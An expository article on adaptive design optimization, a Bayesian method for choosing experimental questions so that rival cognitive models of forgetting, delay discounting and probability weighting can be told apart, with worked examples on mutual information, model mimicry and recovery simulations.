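# Adaptive design optimization for telling apart cognitive models of human choice

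## Why rival models of memory and choice are hard to tell apart

Adaptive design optimization (ADO) is a statistical method for running experiments in which a computer chooses each question based on all the answers so far. It picks the question expected to give the most information about something the experimenter wants to know, such as which of several theories describes the person answering. Psychologists at Ohio State University, among them Daniel Cavagnaro, Jay Myung and Mark Pitt, developed the method from about 2009 for research on memory and decision making. Several theories in those fields predict nearly the same behavior in most experiments, and researchers had been unable to tell them apart after years of ordinary data collection.

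### Models, parameters and noise

A cognitive model is a mathematical account of a mental process that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, describe a model as a family of functions with one or more free parameters. These are numbers the theory leaves open, representing traits that differ between people but stay constant within a person. A model of forgetting might fix the general shape of memory decline and leave its speed open, so different parameter values fit fast and slow forgetters.

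In parameter estimation, experimenters assume that the model is right and estimate a value such as how fast one person forgets. ADO is best known for model discrimination, which means finding out which family of functions produced the answers. This is harder because the experimenter knows neither the right family nor the right parameter values within it.

The models give probabilities instead of definite answers because people are inconsistent. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021) points out that the same person does not always choose the same way when offered the same pair of gambles again. Recall varies too, and someone may remember four words from one list and two from the next after the same delay. A single slip of attention would refute a model that allowed only one answer to each question. Because people's responses are stochastic, meaning that they can differ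 when the same question is repeated, a single answer can shift the evidence only a little.

### Weighing two models against data

In an invented example, an experimenter shows a person three words, and a few seconds later the person recalls two of them. Under model A, the chance of recalling each word is either 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the person's parameter value. Under model B, it is either 0.4 or 0.8. Before seeing the data, the experimenter considers the two models equally probable, and the two parameter values within each model equally probable. These probabilities are called the prior.

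The likelihood is the probability of the observed result given a model and a parameter value. If each word has recall probability p, the likelihood of recalling two out of three words is 3p²(1 − p). For model A, this is 0.096 when p is 0.2 and 0.288 when p is 0.4. For model B, it is 0.288 when p is 0.4 and 0.384 when p is 0.8.

Since nobody knows the person's parameter value, the experimenter averages each model's likelihoods, weighting them by the prior. This average is the marginal likelihood, which is 0.192 for model A and 0.336 for model B. Their ratio, the Bayes factor, is 1.75 in favor of B. Multiplying the prior odds of one to one by 1.75 gives the posterior odds, so the probability of model B after the data is about 0.64. The data also change the parameter probabilities within each model. In model A, the probability that the value is 0.4 rises from one half to three quarters.

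A Bayes factor of 1.75 is weak evidence. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule of thumb in which a Bayes factor below about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 10 and 100 is strong evidence, and one above 100 is decisive. If two models were equally probable before the data, a Bayes factor of 100 gives the favored model a posterior probability of 0.99.

Averaging over parameter values lowers a flexible model's marginal likelihood when the model spreads its predictions over outcomes that did not happen. Suppose model B also allowed a third, equally probable recall rate of 0.1. Its best fit to the data would not change, but its marginal likelihood would fall from 0.336 to 0.233, because a third of its prior would now be on a rate that makes the observed result very improbable. The result of a model comparison therefore depends on the parameter prior as well as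 on the model's equation.

### Forgetting, waiting and risk

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, name three strong competitors among models of forgetting. Each gives the probability p of recalling an item after a delay t:

- power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)
- exponential: p = a·e^(−bt)
- hyperbolic: p = a/(1 + bt)

In all three models, a is the recall probability at zero delay and b controls how fast memory fades, but the fading slows down differently in each. On an exponential curve, recall falls by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, so if it halves in ten seconds, it halves again in the next ten. On a hyperbolic curve, the second halving takes twice as long as the first. A power curve drops steeply at the start and then flattens, because recall halves each time t + 1 grows by a constant factor.

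Two of these shapes reappear in research on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it. With an amount A, a delay D and a discount rate k, the exponential model puts the present value at A·e^(−kD) and the hyperbolic model at A/(1 + kD). Economists have been much more willing than psychologists to keep the exponential form. The two models can predict different choices when both rewards are delayed further. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 per day values $100 in 20 days at $50, and so would choose $60 now instead. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the $60 is worth $15 and the $100 is worth $20, so the same person now prefers the $100. An exponential discounter's preference never reverses this way, because the ratio of the two values depends only on the 20 days between the rewards.

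The older theory of choices between gambles is expected utility, in which a gamble's value is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. In this theory, people avoid risk because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But a smooth utility function is almost a straight line over a few dollars, so people should be nearly neutral toward small risks. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* notes that they often turn down very small bets at better than fair odds. The theory also has trouble with extreme probabilities. In experiments, people have priced a 5 percent chance of $100 at about $14, well above the average payoff of $5, and a 95 percent chance at about $78, well below the average payoff of $95. This pattern holds over a wide range of payoffs, so the utility of money can't explain it.

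Prospect theory, due to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, adds a probability weighting function w(p), which turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision. *Self-Distancing Reduces Probability-Weighting Biases* uses Tversky and Kahneman's version:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

together with a value function v(x) = x^α for the prizes. When γ is 1, weights equal probabilities. When γ lies between 0 and 1, small probabilities weigh too much and large ones too little. At γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.13 and one of 0.95 gets about 0.79, and even with α at 1 that reproduces the two prices above to within a dollar or so.

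### From values to choices

The forgetting equations already yield probabilities, and each tested word behaves like the toss of a biased coin. The discounting and gambling models yield only values, so they need a choice rule to turn a difference in value into a probability of choosing. A common one is the logistic rule, which *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* applies to pairs of lotteries. For options A and B with values V_A and V_B,

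P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The parameter β sets the amount of noise in the choices, and a higher β means less noise. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, whatever the options are. If A is worth one unit more than B, the probability of choosing A is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Errors are most frequent when the two values are close.

Some researchers use a choice rule with a constant error rate, so that a person picks the less valued option on, say, a quarter of all trials, however large the difference in value. The choice rule is part of the model, just as the value function is, and a wrong assumption about noise can be mistaken for a finding about values. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, for example, considers people who always maximize expected utility but whose utility function varies at random from one occasion to the next.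 When these people state the sure amount they regard as equal to a simple gamble, their average answers can look like those of people with stable preferences who distort probabilities.

### How one model imitates another

Wilcox's result is an example of model mimicry, in which one model, with suitable parameters, can reproduce data that another model generated. The forgetting curves are a simpler example. The table gives the recall probabilities from the three equations, with parameter values chosen to bring the curves close together at intermediate delays.

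| Delay (seconds) | Power (a = 0.90, b = 0.40) | Exponential (a = 0.41, b = 0.020) | Hyperbolic (a = 0.45, b = 0.033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

At the five delays from 10 to 30 seconds, the three curves stay within one percentage point of each other. An experimenter who tested memory only in that range could find that a power curve fits very well and still learn almost nothing about whether the power model is right.

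A test at 1 second would not distinguish the models either, even though the power and exponential curves in the table are 28 points apart there, because an exponential curve with a higher starting level can also pass through 0.68. But the exponential model cannot match the power curve at several well-spread delays with a single pair of parameter values. The power curve falls from 0.68 at 1 second to 0.34 at 10 seconds. An exponential curve through both points halves again over the next nine seconds, to about 0.17 at 19 seconds, when the power curve is still at 0.27.

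Two models are harder to tell apart when the experimenter knows less about their parameters. Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, plotted how many correct answers out of 100 the power and exponential models predict at different delays, once with a very narrow range of parameters and once with a realistic range. With the narrow range, it is easy to see which delays to test. At 5 seconds, the power model predicts about 15 correct answers and the exponential model about 35, and the likely ranges around those figures do not overlap. With the realistic range, the predictions spread out and overlap, and the experimenter cannot pick out a good delay by eye.

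Discounting models overlap in the same way. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 and an exponential discounter with k = 0.035 both value $100 in 20 days at about $50. Their valuations differ by about $4 at 10 days and about $5 at 30 days, which is easily lost in the noise of actual choices. But at 100 days the values are roughly $17 and $3, respectively.

The gambling models may be the worst case, because the dispute extends to the exact form of the weighting function. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed a family whose two-parameter version is w(p) = exp(−s(−ln p)^r). A rival family, which *Probabilistic Inference* takes from Zhang and Maloney, is a straight line when both the probability and its weight are expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Its two parameters are the slope of the line and the point p₀ at which the weight equals the probability. The two formulas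 come from different ideas about how people handle probability, but they can produce nearly the same curve. With r = 0.6 and s = 1 in the first, and a slope of 0.6 and p₀ = 0.37 in the second, the curves stay within about two percentage points of each other for all probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

That small gap rarely affects choices. A choice between two gambles shows only which one the person prefers, so two weighting functions make different predictions only when they rank the gambles in opposite orders. In a count of 5,940 pairs of gambles over three fixed prizes, with probabilities in steps of 0.05, two weighting functions with similar curves predicted different choices on only 201 pairs, or 3.4 percent. An experimenter who drew 30 of these pairs at random would get, on average, one that could distinguish the functions, and would have about a one in three chance of getting none.

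That count leaves out noise, which makes the functions even harder to tell apart. Two similar functions rank a pair of gambles differently only when the gambles have nearly equal value under both. For those pairs, the logistic rule predicts that each gamble will be chosen close to half the time, so even a well-chosen question may need many repetitions, or many related questions, before the difference is detectable.

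### Why more participants did not settle it

Memory researchers have tried to decide between the three forgetting models by running bigger experiments. According to Cavagnaro and colleagues, they tested large numbers of people, measured recall at more delays (eight instead of five, for example), and repeated the experiments with different tasks and populations. The results gave no decisive support to any of the models and were inconsistent from one study to the next.

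More data shrinks the random error around each measured recall rate, but it does not change the distance between the models' predictions. If two models make identical predictions, no sample is large enough to separate them. For the power and exponential curves in the table, the unrounded predictions at 20 seconds are 0.266 and 0.275. An experimenter would need roughly 11,000 recall attempts for that gap to reach twice the standard error of the measurement. At 1 second, about a dozen attempts would be enough.

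Pooling data across people can even mislead. Suppose everyone starts with perfect recall and forgets exponentially, half of them with b = 0.3 and half with b = 0.02. The group average falls by 44 percent in the first five seconds and by only 23 percent in the next five. An exponential curve would fall by the same percentage in both intervals, so the average would count against the exponential model even though the model is true of every person.

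Researchers were already choosing questions carefully before ADO. For *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, the experimenters simulated nine agents, ranging from shallow to steep discounters, for each of three discounting models, and selected choices that helped to tell the models apart. They left out pairs in which a much larger reward required only slightly more effort or delay, because they expected everyone to take the larger reward regardless of how they discounted. But a list drawn up in advance has to serve every participant, and a question that separates the models for a steep discounter may have an obvious answer for a shallow one.

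Intuition is also a poor guide to which questions are informative. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 test by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioral science to set two features of an economic game so that rival models of players' behavior would make predictions as different as possible. In simulations and in experiments with people, the experts' design cost more and yielded less information than the one a computer found.

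## How the method picks the next question

ADO scores each possible question before anybody answers it, so that a computer can search for informative ones. The scoring formula comes from Bayesian decision theory, which treats an experiment as a choice made under uncertainty. The experimenter picks a design, such as a delay or a pair of lotteries to present, and the value of that choice depends on the answer. In ADO, the value is how much the answer teaches the experimenter about the models, and a design's score is the average value over all possible answers.

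### Scoring a question

Let d be a design, y an answer, m a model and θ_m the parameters of that model. The local utility u(d, θ_m, y) is the value of getting answer y from design d when model m, with parameters θ_m, is true. The experimenter knows neither the true model nor its parameters nor the answer in advance, so Cavagnaro and colleagues average over all three:

U(d) = Σ_m p(m) ∫∫ u(d, θ_m, y) p(y | θ_m, d) p(θ_m) dy dθ_m

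Simulating many experiments would give the same average. In each one, a computer draws a model from the prior, draws parameter values for that model, draws an answer according to the model's probabilities, and records the payoff.

The choice of u depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. For telling models apart, Cavagnaro and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio between the true model's probability after the answer and its probability before:

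u(d, θ_m, y) = log [ p(m | y, d) / p(m) ]

The payoff is positive if the answer raises the probability of the true model and negative if it lowers it. With base-2 logarithms, the payoff is measured in bits, so doubling the true model's probability gives a payoff of one bit and halving it gives minus one.

This u does not contain θ_m, so the integral over parameters acts only on the probability of the answer. It turns p(y | θ_m, d) into p(y | m, d), which is the marginal likelihood:

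U(d) = Σ_m ∫ p(m) p(y | m, d) log [ p(m | y, d) / p(m) ] dy

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so U(d) splits into two parts. In the part with log p(m), the probabilities of the answers add up to one under each model and drop out. What remains is −Σ p(m) log p(m), the entropy H(M), which measures how uncertain the experimenter is about the model before asking. In the other part, Bayes' rule allows p(m) p(y | m, d) to be rewritten as p(y | d) p(m | y, d). That part is then the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the possible answers, with a minus sign in front. Its symbol is H(M | Y, d), and the result is

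U(d) = H(M) − H(M | Y, d) = I(M; Y | d)

I(M; Y | d) is the mutual information between the model M and the answer Y under design d, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model. The uncertainty before the answer, H(M), is the same for every design, so the best design is the one that leaves the least uncertainty on average.

Mutual information is symmetric, so U(d) also equals H(Y | d) − H(Y | M, d), which is often easier to calculate. In this form, a good question is one whose answer is hard to predict without knowing which model is true, but easy to predict with that knowledge. A question scores zero if everybody answers it the same way, or if every model predicts a 50/50 chance of either answer.

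The criterion also works for any number of models. Bayes' rule turns the local utility into −log Σ_k p(k) BF(k, m), where BF(k, m) is the Bayes factor for model k over the true model m. The utility is therefore large when the answer gives every rival model a small Bayes factor. Some other criteria, such as the expected Bayes factor between two models, compare models in pairs, and Cavagnaro and colleagues point out that this can cause problems with three or more candidates.

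The measure is much older than ADO. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived it from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Perception researchers later used it to estimate sensory thresholds, and Paninski, in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proved a theorem on the effectiveness of choosing every input this way. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, applied it to telling cognitive models apart by treating the model's identity as another unknown. At about the same time, Busetto et al. (2009), in *Optimized Expected Information Gain for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, used an equivalent criterion to choose among 18 published models of a biochemical signaling pathway.

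Lindley's distinction between knowledge and decisions matters when an experiment has goals besides learning. A clinical trial, for example, may aim both to give patients good treatment and to learn which treatment is best, but mutual information does not account for the patients' outcomes. *Active Inference with People* (2026) recommends decision theory with explicit rewards for such experiments.

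### A worked example

Suppose models A and B are equally probable, and the experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question. Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.5. There are four possible combinations of true model and answer.

| True model and answer | Probability | Posterior of the true model | Payoff (bits) | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 0.45 | 0.643 | 0.363 | 0.163 |
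| A, no | 0.05 | 0.167 | −1.585 | −0.079 |
| B, yes | 0.25 | 0.357 | −0.485 | −0.121 |
| B, no | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.737 | 0.184 |

The last column adds up to 0.147 bits. Two equally probable models have an entropy of one bit, so this question should remove about 15 percent of the uncertainty on average. The answer will point toward the wrong model 30 percent of the time, but a question can never increase the average uncertainty. The symmetric formula gives the same result. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and the average entropy once the model is known is 0.735 bits.

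Other questions could be much more or less informative. If A predicted 0.9 and B predicted 0.1, the answer would provide 0.531 bits, but if B predicted 0.8 instead, it would provide only 0.014. The score depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.007 bits, while predictions of 0.99 and 0.89, which are just as far apart, give 0.037. The second pair scores higher because the rare answer "no" is eleven times as probable under one model as under the other.

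Suppose a quarter of the answers are flipped at random, perhaps because people press the wrong key. A's prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.7, B's stays at 0.5, and the value of the question drops from 0.147 to 0.030 bits. If A is true and the experimenter keeps repeating the question, they need about 13 answers to reach a Bayes factor of 100 without the flips and about 56 with them.

Noise can also change the ranking of the questions. With the same flips, the predictions of 0.99 and 0.89 move to 0.745 and 0.695, and that question is worth 0.0022 bits. The question with predictions of 0.55 and 0.45 is worth 0.0018 bits. The first question was worth five times as much as the second without flips, but that advantage almost disappears because a "no" might now be a wrong keypress and is no longer strong evidence. Unless the experimenter includes the flips in each model's choice rule, the computer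 will overrate questions whose value depends on rare answers.

### The loop

An experiment with ADO begins with priors. Each of the K models usually starts with a probability of 1/K, and each also needs a prior over its own parameters. These priors can come from general knowledge or earlier data. *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kim, Pitt and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ADO that learns them during the experiment. After each participant, the computer updates its description of the population and uses it to start the next participant's session.

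The computer then scores the possible designs and presents the one with the highest expected utility. The person answers, and Bayes' rule updates both levels of belief:

- parameters within each model: new p(θ_m) ∝ p(y | θ_m, d) × old p(θ_m)
- models: new p(m) ∝ p(y | m, d) × old p(m)

The posteriors become the priors for the next trial, and the cycle repeats until the experimenter's stopping rule is met. The rule may be a fixed number of trials or a threshold, such as a posterior probability of 0.99 for one model. Busetto et al. derive a stopping rule from the information measure.

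A simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues illustrates the cycle with the power and exponential models of forgetting. The simulated person forgot exponentially, and each stage tested 30 items after a single delay. The computer first chose a delay of 16.1 seconds, and the person recalled 7 of the 30 items. That result slightly favored the wrong model, lowering the probability of the exponential model from 0.50 to 0.35.

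But the result also narrowed down the parameters, which made it possible to find a better question. Suppose recall starts at two thirds, the average under the priors in that simulation. An exponential curve that passes through 7 out of 30 at 16 seconds drops almost to zero by 96 seconds, while a power curve through the same point still predicts about 4 items. The computer chose 96.4 seconds next. The person recalled nothing, and the probability of the exponential model rose to 0.70. A third test at 96.8 seconds, again with no items recalled, raised it to 0.98.

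The second answer was not enough to tell the models apart because the power model still had many possible parameter values, some of which allowed very low recall at long delays. The computer has to average over all the possible values. Each model's average predictions, which Sloman and colleagues describe as a moving target, change as answers accumulate and the parameter distributions narrow. A delay that was useless at the start can therefore become the best one available.

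### Searching the designs

The integrals in U(d) rarely have exact solutions, and the computer must evaluate them for many designs while the participant waits. Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways.

One approach is to replace every continuous range with a grid of values. Zhu and Gu (2020), in *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?*, represented the exponential forgetting model with 20 values for each of its two parameters and 50 delays. Their simulated participant studied 15 words, which gives 16 possible scores, so a table of 320,000 probabilities can hold all the model's predictions. With this table in memory, scoring a delay takes only multiplication and addition. The computer weights each entry by the current probability of its parameter values, adds up the weighted entries to get p(y | m, d), and does the same for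 the other models. After the participant answers, it multiplies the parameter probabilities by the matching entries and rescales them to add up to one.

Grids are simple and check every listed design, but they grow quickly. Four parameters with 20 values each make 160,000 combinations, and six make 64 million. Designs with several parts cause the same problem. For example, there are 9,880 ways to choose a set of three different delays from the whole seconds from 1 to 40. According to Kim and colleagues, parallel computing on graphics processors has made some grid-based problems solvable in real time.

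The other approach, annealed sampling, avoids computing U(d) for each design. Cavagnaro and colleagues took it from work by the statistician Peter Müller and others. The computer treats the design as random and draws it together with simulated parameter values and answers, weighting the probability of each combination by its payoff. Across all the draws, each design appears with a frequency proportional to U(d), so the most frequent design is the best one.

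If the computer draws designs in proportion to their utility U(d), it needs a very large number of draws to tell similar designs apart. A design with a utility of 0.10 bits would turn up only ten times for every nine times that a 0.09-bit design did. So the computer attaches J independent sets of simulated parameters and answers to each design, which makes the frequency proportional to U(d)^J. At J = 50, the better design turns up about 194 times as often. The computer starts at J = 1 and increases J gradually, because a sampler that begins with very sharp peaks can get stuck on a low one. This is called simulated annealing, after the metalworking process in which slow cooling lets a metal settle into a more stable structure.

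The sampler requires nonnegative payoffs, but the logarithmic payoff can be negative, as the table above shows. One fix is to add a constant to every payoff, which raises all the designs' scores equally and so doesn't change which design is best. Sampling may also return a design that is good but not the best. This makes the experiment less efficient but doesn't bias its conclusion, because Bayes' rule applies to the answer from any design.

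### Learning about the model or about its parameters

Sloman and colleagues write the criterion in a general form, I(Φ; Y | d), where Φ is whatever the experimenter wants to learn about. Φ is the model in discrimination and the parameters in estimation, where the criterion is the expected value of log [ p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) ]. Kim and colleagues explain that the parameters still affect the predictions in discrimination, but the experimenter averages them out of the probabilities inside the logarithm. Learning about the parameters therefore does not by itself raise a design's score.

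The two goals can call for very different questions. Suppose model A now has one parameter with two equally probable values. Under one value, A gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, and under the other, 0.9. Model B still gives 0.5. A's average prediction is also 0.5, so neither answer changes the probability of either model, and the question provides 0 bits of information for telling the models apart.

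The same answer does carry information about A's parameter. If A is true, a "yes" raises the probability that the parameter is 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 0.53 bits of information. Because A has a 0.5 probability of being true, the answer gives an average of 0.27 bits about the model and parameter together, all of it about the parameter. An experimenter using a joint criterion, known as total entropy, would therefore consider the question good, while one using the discrimination criterion would skip it.

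### Questions that work only in combination

Skipping this question would be a mistake if the experimenter has time to ask it twice. Under A, a person who answered "yes" once will probably answer "yes" again, because the first answer makes the higher parameter value more likely. The two answers agree with probability 0.82 under A (0.9² + 0.1²) and 0.5 under B. If they agree, the probability of A rises to 0.62, and if they disagree, it falls to 0.26. Asking twice gives an average of 0.085 bits of information about which model is correct, although asking once gives none.

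On each trial, ADO in its usual form selects the design with the highest expected information from the next answer, without accounting for what that answer would make possible later. Researchers call this strategy myopic or greedy. Suppose the only alternative to the question worth 0 bits is one for which A predicts 0.6, whatever its parameter, and B predicts 0.5. This alternative is worth 0.007 bits, so ADO selects it. Two answers to it are worth about 0.015 bits, roughly a sixth of what the rejected question would have given. Those answers give no information about A's parameter, so the rejected question stays at 0 bits and ADO keeps selecting the weaker one on every later trial.

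This example is extreme, since real models seldom make exactly equal average predictions and most questions also give some information about parameters. But the same thing can happen in other settings. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study pairs of models of environments whose behavior depends on past events. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can wait or run. Waiting produces a random signal, left or right, under both models. Running afterwards always repeats the first signal under one model, but produces a new random signal under the other. The first wait gives no information about which model is right, but without it the run would have no signal to repeat. An agent that always waits can collect any amount of data without changing the odds between the two models. The rule used to choose actions had the same defect in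 three of their four test environments, and in each case an experiment that their algorithm identified removed it.

A computer can plan ahead with dynamic programming, which works backward from the last question. To plan two trials, it takes each possible first design and each possible answer, updates the beliefs, and finds the best second design for that situation. The value of a first design is then its own expected information plus the average value of the best follow-up:

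V(d₁) = U(d₁) + Σ_y p(y | d₁) × max over d₂ of U(d₂ | y, d₁)

Computing time grows exponentially with the number of trials planned ahead. With 50 designs and two possible answers per trial, planning two trials takes about 100 times as long as planning one, and an exact plan for ten takes about 10¹⁸ times as long.

For parameter estimation, Zhu and Gu found that planning two trials ahead gained almost no more information than greedy choice. They compared the two strategies on models of exponential forgetting, the detection of faint visual stimuli, and drivers' decisions about when a gap in traffic is wide enough to merge into. They ran between 80 and 200 trials per simulated experiment and repeated each experiment at least 5,000 times. The largest advantage of planning was 1.4 percent of the greedy strategy's one-trial utility in the memory model, and less than 0.6 percent in the other two.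 The advantage was small because the best second question had nearly the same utility whichever question came first.

Zhu and Gu also argue that planning three or more trials ahead should add even less. This argument is weaker than the simulations because it assumes that their finding, that two-trial planning adds little, also holds at each further step.

Their result does not extend to discrimination. In estimation, the answers are statistically independent once the parameters are known, so two questions together can never give more information about the parameters than the sum of what each would give if asked first. If no single question is informative, no sequence of questions is either. In discrimination, the parameters remain uncertain even when the model is known, so answers that depend on the same parameters can be statistically dependent. Two questions that each give 0 bits alone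 can therefore give 0.085 bits together.

Planning ahead sometimes helps even in estimation. Kim, in *Dynamic programming*, planned over the whole remaining experiment when measuring sensory thresholds, and found that looking further ahead helps under some conditions, while under others only the next trial matters. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) proves that, for a Bayesian regression model under a technical condition, choosing data points greedily leads to nearly as small an error as planning the whole sequence. The proof covers prediction error, not the choice between rival models.

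Experimenters have options that require less computation than full planning. They can treat a block of trials as a single design, as Cavagnaro and colleagues did when they tested 30 items at each delay. In the example with A and B, scoring pairs of questions would reveal the 0.085 bits immediately. Experimenters can also do the planning before the participant arrives. Deep adaptive design uses simulated experiments to train a policy, a rule that maps the answers so far to the next question. *Step-DAD* (2025) adds periodic retraining during the live experiment so that the policy can adjust to the participant's actual answers.

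## Simulations in which the true model is known

A direct test of whether ADO picks the right model requires a computer simulation, because experimenters never find out for certain which model describes a real person. The experimenter chooses a model and its parameter values, and the computer uses them to generate noisy answers. The experimenter then analyzes the answers as if they came from an unknown person and checks whether the analysis picks the model that produced them. Psychologists call this a model-recovery simulation.

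Researchers usually repeat the simulation many times for every candidate model and report the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often each model wins when each model is true. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of learning, simulated 1,000 data sets from each of seven models and fitted all seven models to every data set, for a total of 49,000 fits. It left out parameter values close to zero, because a complex model whose extra parameter is near zero behaves like a simpler one. Real people may have such values, so leaving them out can make recovery look easier than it is.

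*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* warns against reading a confusion matrix backward. The matrix gives the chance that an analysis picks a model if that model is true, but an experimenter with real data needs the chance that a model is true if the analysis picks it. Suppose an analysis picks model A for 90 percent of the data sets that A generates, and picks model B for only 60 percent of those that B generates. If the two models are equally probable beforehand, the analysis is right 86 percent of the time when it picks B but only 69 percent of the time when it picks A, even though B is harder to recover.

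*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats the recovery check as a critical step before any data collection. If the analysis can't find the true model in simulated data, the real experiment will probably be uninformative too, and the experimenter should revise the models before running it.

### Measuring mimicry

Simulations can also measure how well one model imitates another. *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data* (Navarro, Pitt and Myung, 2004) introduced a technique for this called landscaping. The computer draws random parameter values for model A, calculates the predicted recall at each delay, and adds noise by simulating a fixed number of recall attempts. It then fits both model A and model B to the simulated data by maximum likelihood, finding the parameter values that make the data most probable. The difference between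 the logarithms of the two maximized likelihoods, called the log odds, measures how much better A fits its own data than B does. After 1,000 such data sets, the computer repeats the procedure with B generating the data.

Navarro and colleagues applied this to four models of forgetting, using the delays and sample sizes of published experiments. Two of the models were a hyperbolic curve and a sum of exponentials, which adds a fast-fading memory store, a slow-fading one and a permanent residue. With the design of a 1925 experiment, the hyperbolic model fitted data generated from it better than the sum of exponentials did, by an average of 4.5 log units. On data generated from the sum of exponentials, the hyperbolic model fitted worse by an average of 23.5 log units.

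This asymmetry shows that the sum of exponentials is the more flexible model. It can reproduce most of the hyperbolic model's patterns, along with many that the hyperbolic model can't. If people forget according to the sum of exponentials, data from this design could show which model is correct, but if they forget hyperbolically, both models will usually fit fairly well.

In the extreme case, one model contains the other. An exponential curve is a sum of exponentials with all but one term set to zero, so the larger model always fits exponential data at least as well as the exponential model, and often slightly better because its extra parameters also fit the noise. An experimenter who chose the model with the better fit would never choose the exponential. Navarro and colleagues found the same problem with two models of how people sort objects into categories, one of which has an extra parameter.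 Choosing by fit alone assigned every data set to the larger model. Even after a correction for flexibility, 67 percent of the data sets generated by the smaller model were assigned to the larger one. The marginal likelihoods used in ADO reduce this bias.

Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, proposed a related method that starts from the data an experimenter already has. The experimenter fits both models to those data, generates many artificial data sets from each fitted model, and fits both models to every artificial data set. This gives two distributions of the difference in fit, one from the data generated by each model. The experimenter must then decide which distribution the real difference came from, which Schultheis and Singhaniya, in *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting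 Method*, describe as a classification problem.

Simulations can support the model that fits the real data worse. Suppose that flexible model B fits worse than model A by an average of one log unit on data simulated from A, and better by an average of nine on data simulated from B, with about the same spread in both cases. If B fits the real data better by two log units, that result is still more typical of data from A.

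Navarro and colleagues also measured how much experimental design affects mimicry. With six delays, raising the number of recall attempts per delay from 280 to 1,728 increased the hyperbolic model's average deficit on data from the sum of exponentials from 3.9 to 94.3. In 12 of the 25 designs they took from the literature, no pair of models had an average difference above 10, and they judged that none of these 12 could easily separate any of the four models. Many of the older forgetting experiments therefore had little chance of distinguishing the models.

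Besides collecting more data, asking a different kind of question can help identify the true model. Two models of speech perception disagree on how people combine the sound of a syllable with the sight of the speaker's lips. One averages the support from the two sources and the other multiplies it. If sound and sight each give "ba" a support of 0.9, the averaging model predicts "ba" with probability 0.9 and the multiplying model with 0.99. But the averaging model can also predict 0.99 if the support from each source is stronger. In simulations with 16 combinations of sound and picture, the multiplying model fit better for 30 percent of the data sets generated by the averaging model. Adding ten stimuli with only sound or only a picture, which measure the support from each source directly, reduced this to 1 percent.

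### ADO against fixed and random delays

Cavagnaro and colleagues compared ADO with two other ways of choosing delays, using the simulated participant with exponential forgetting whose first three tests appear above. With ADO, the probability of the true model passed 0.95 after three stages, or 90 recall attempts. It passed 0.999 after a fourth stage, which used a delay of 4.3 seconds.

With delays drawn at random between 0 and 100 seconds, the probability reached 0.90 after 180 attempts. The fixed design used ten delays from a published experiment, bunched near zero and ending at 99 seconds, with three attempts at each delay in every stage. It also needed about 180 attempts to produce evidence similar to ADO's.

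These figures describe typical runs, not averages over many. Cavagnaro and colleagues repeated the simulations and report that random delays occasionally did very well, while unlikely answers sometimes hindered ADO. The simulated person was also unusual, since the probability of a forgetting rate that high was only about 0.001 under the exponential model's prior. Under their priors, the exponential model predicted about 17 correct answers out of 30 at the first delay and the power model predicted about 12, so the actual result of 7 favored the power model.

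Sanchez, Daunizeau and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology*, repeated the comparison with 30 simulated people, all of whom forgot according to the power model. Their version of ADO chose the delay that minimized an approximate bound on the probability of picking the wrong model, instead of maximizing mutual information. The average probability of the true model reached 0.95 after about three stages with ADO and after seven with the ten fixed delays. With random delays, it was still below 0.95 after ten stages. ADO reduced the number of stages by about as much as in the earlier simulation, even though the true model and the scoring rule had changed.

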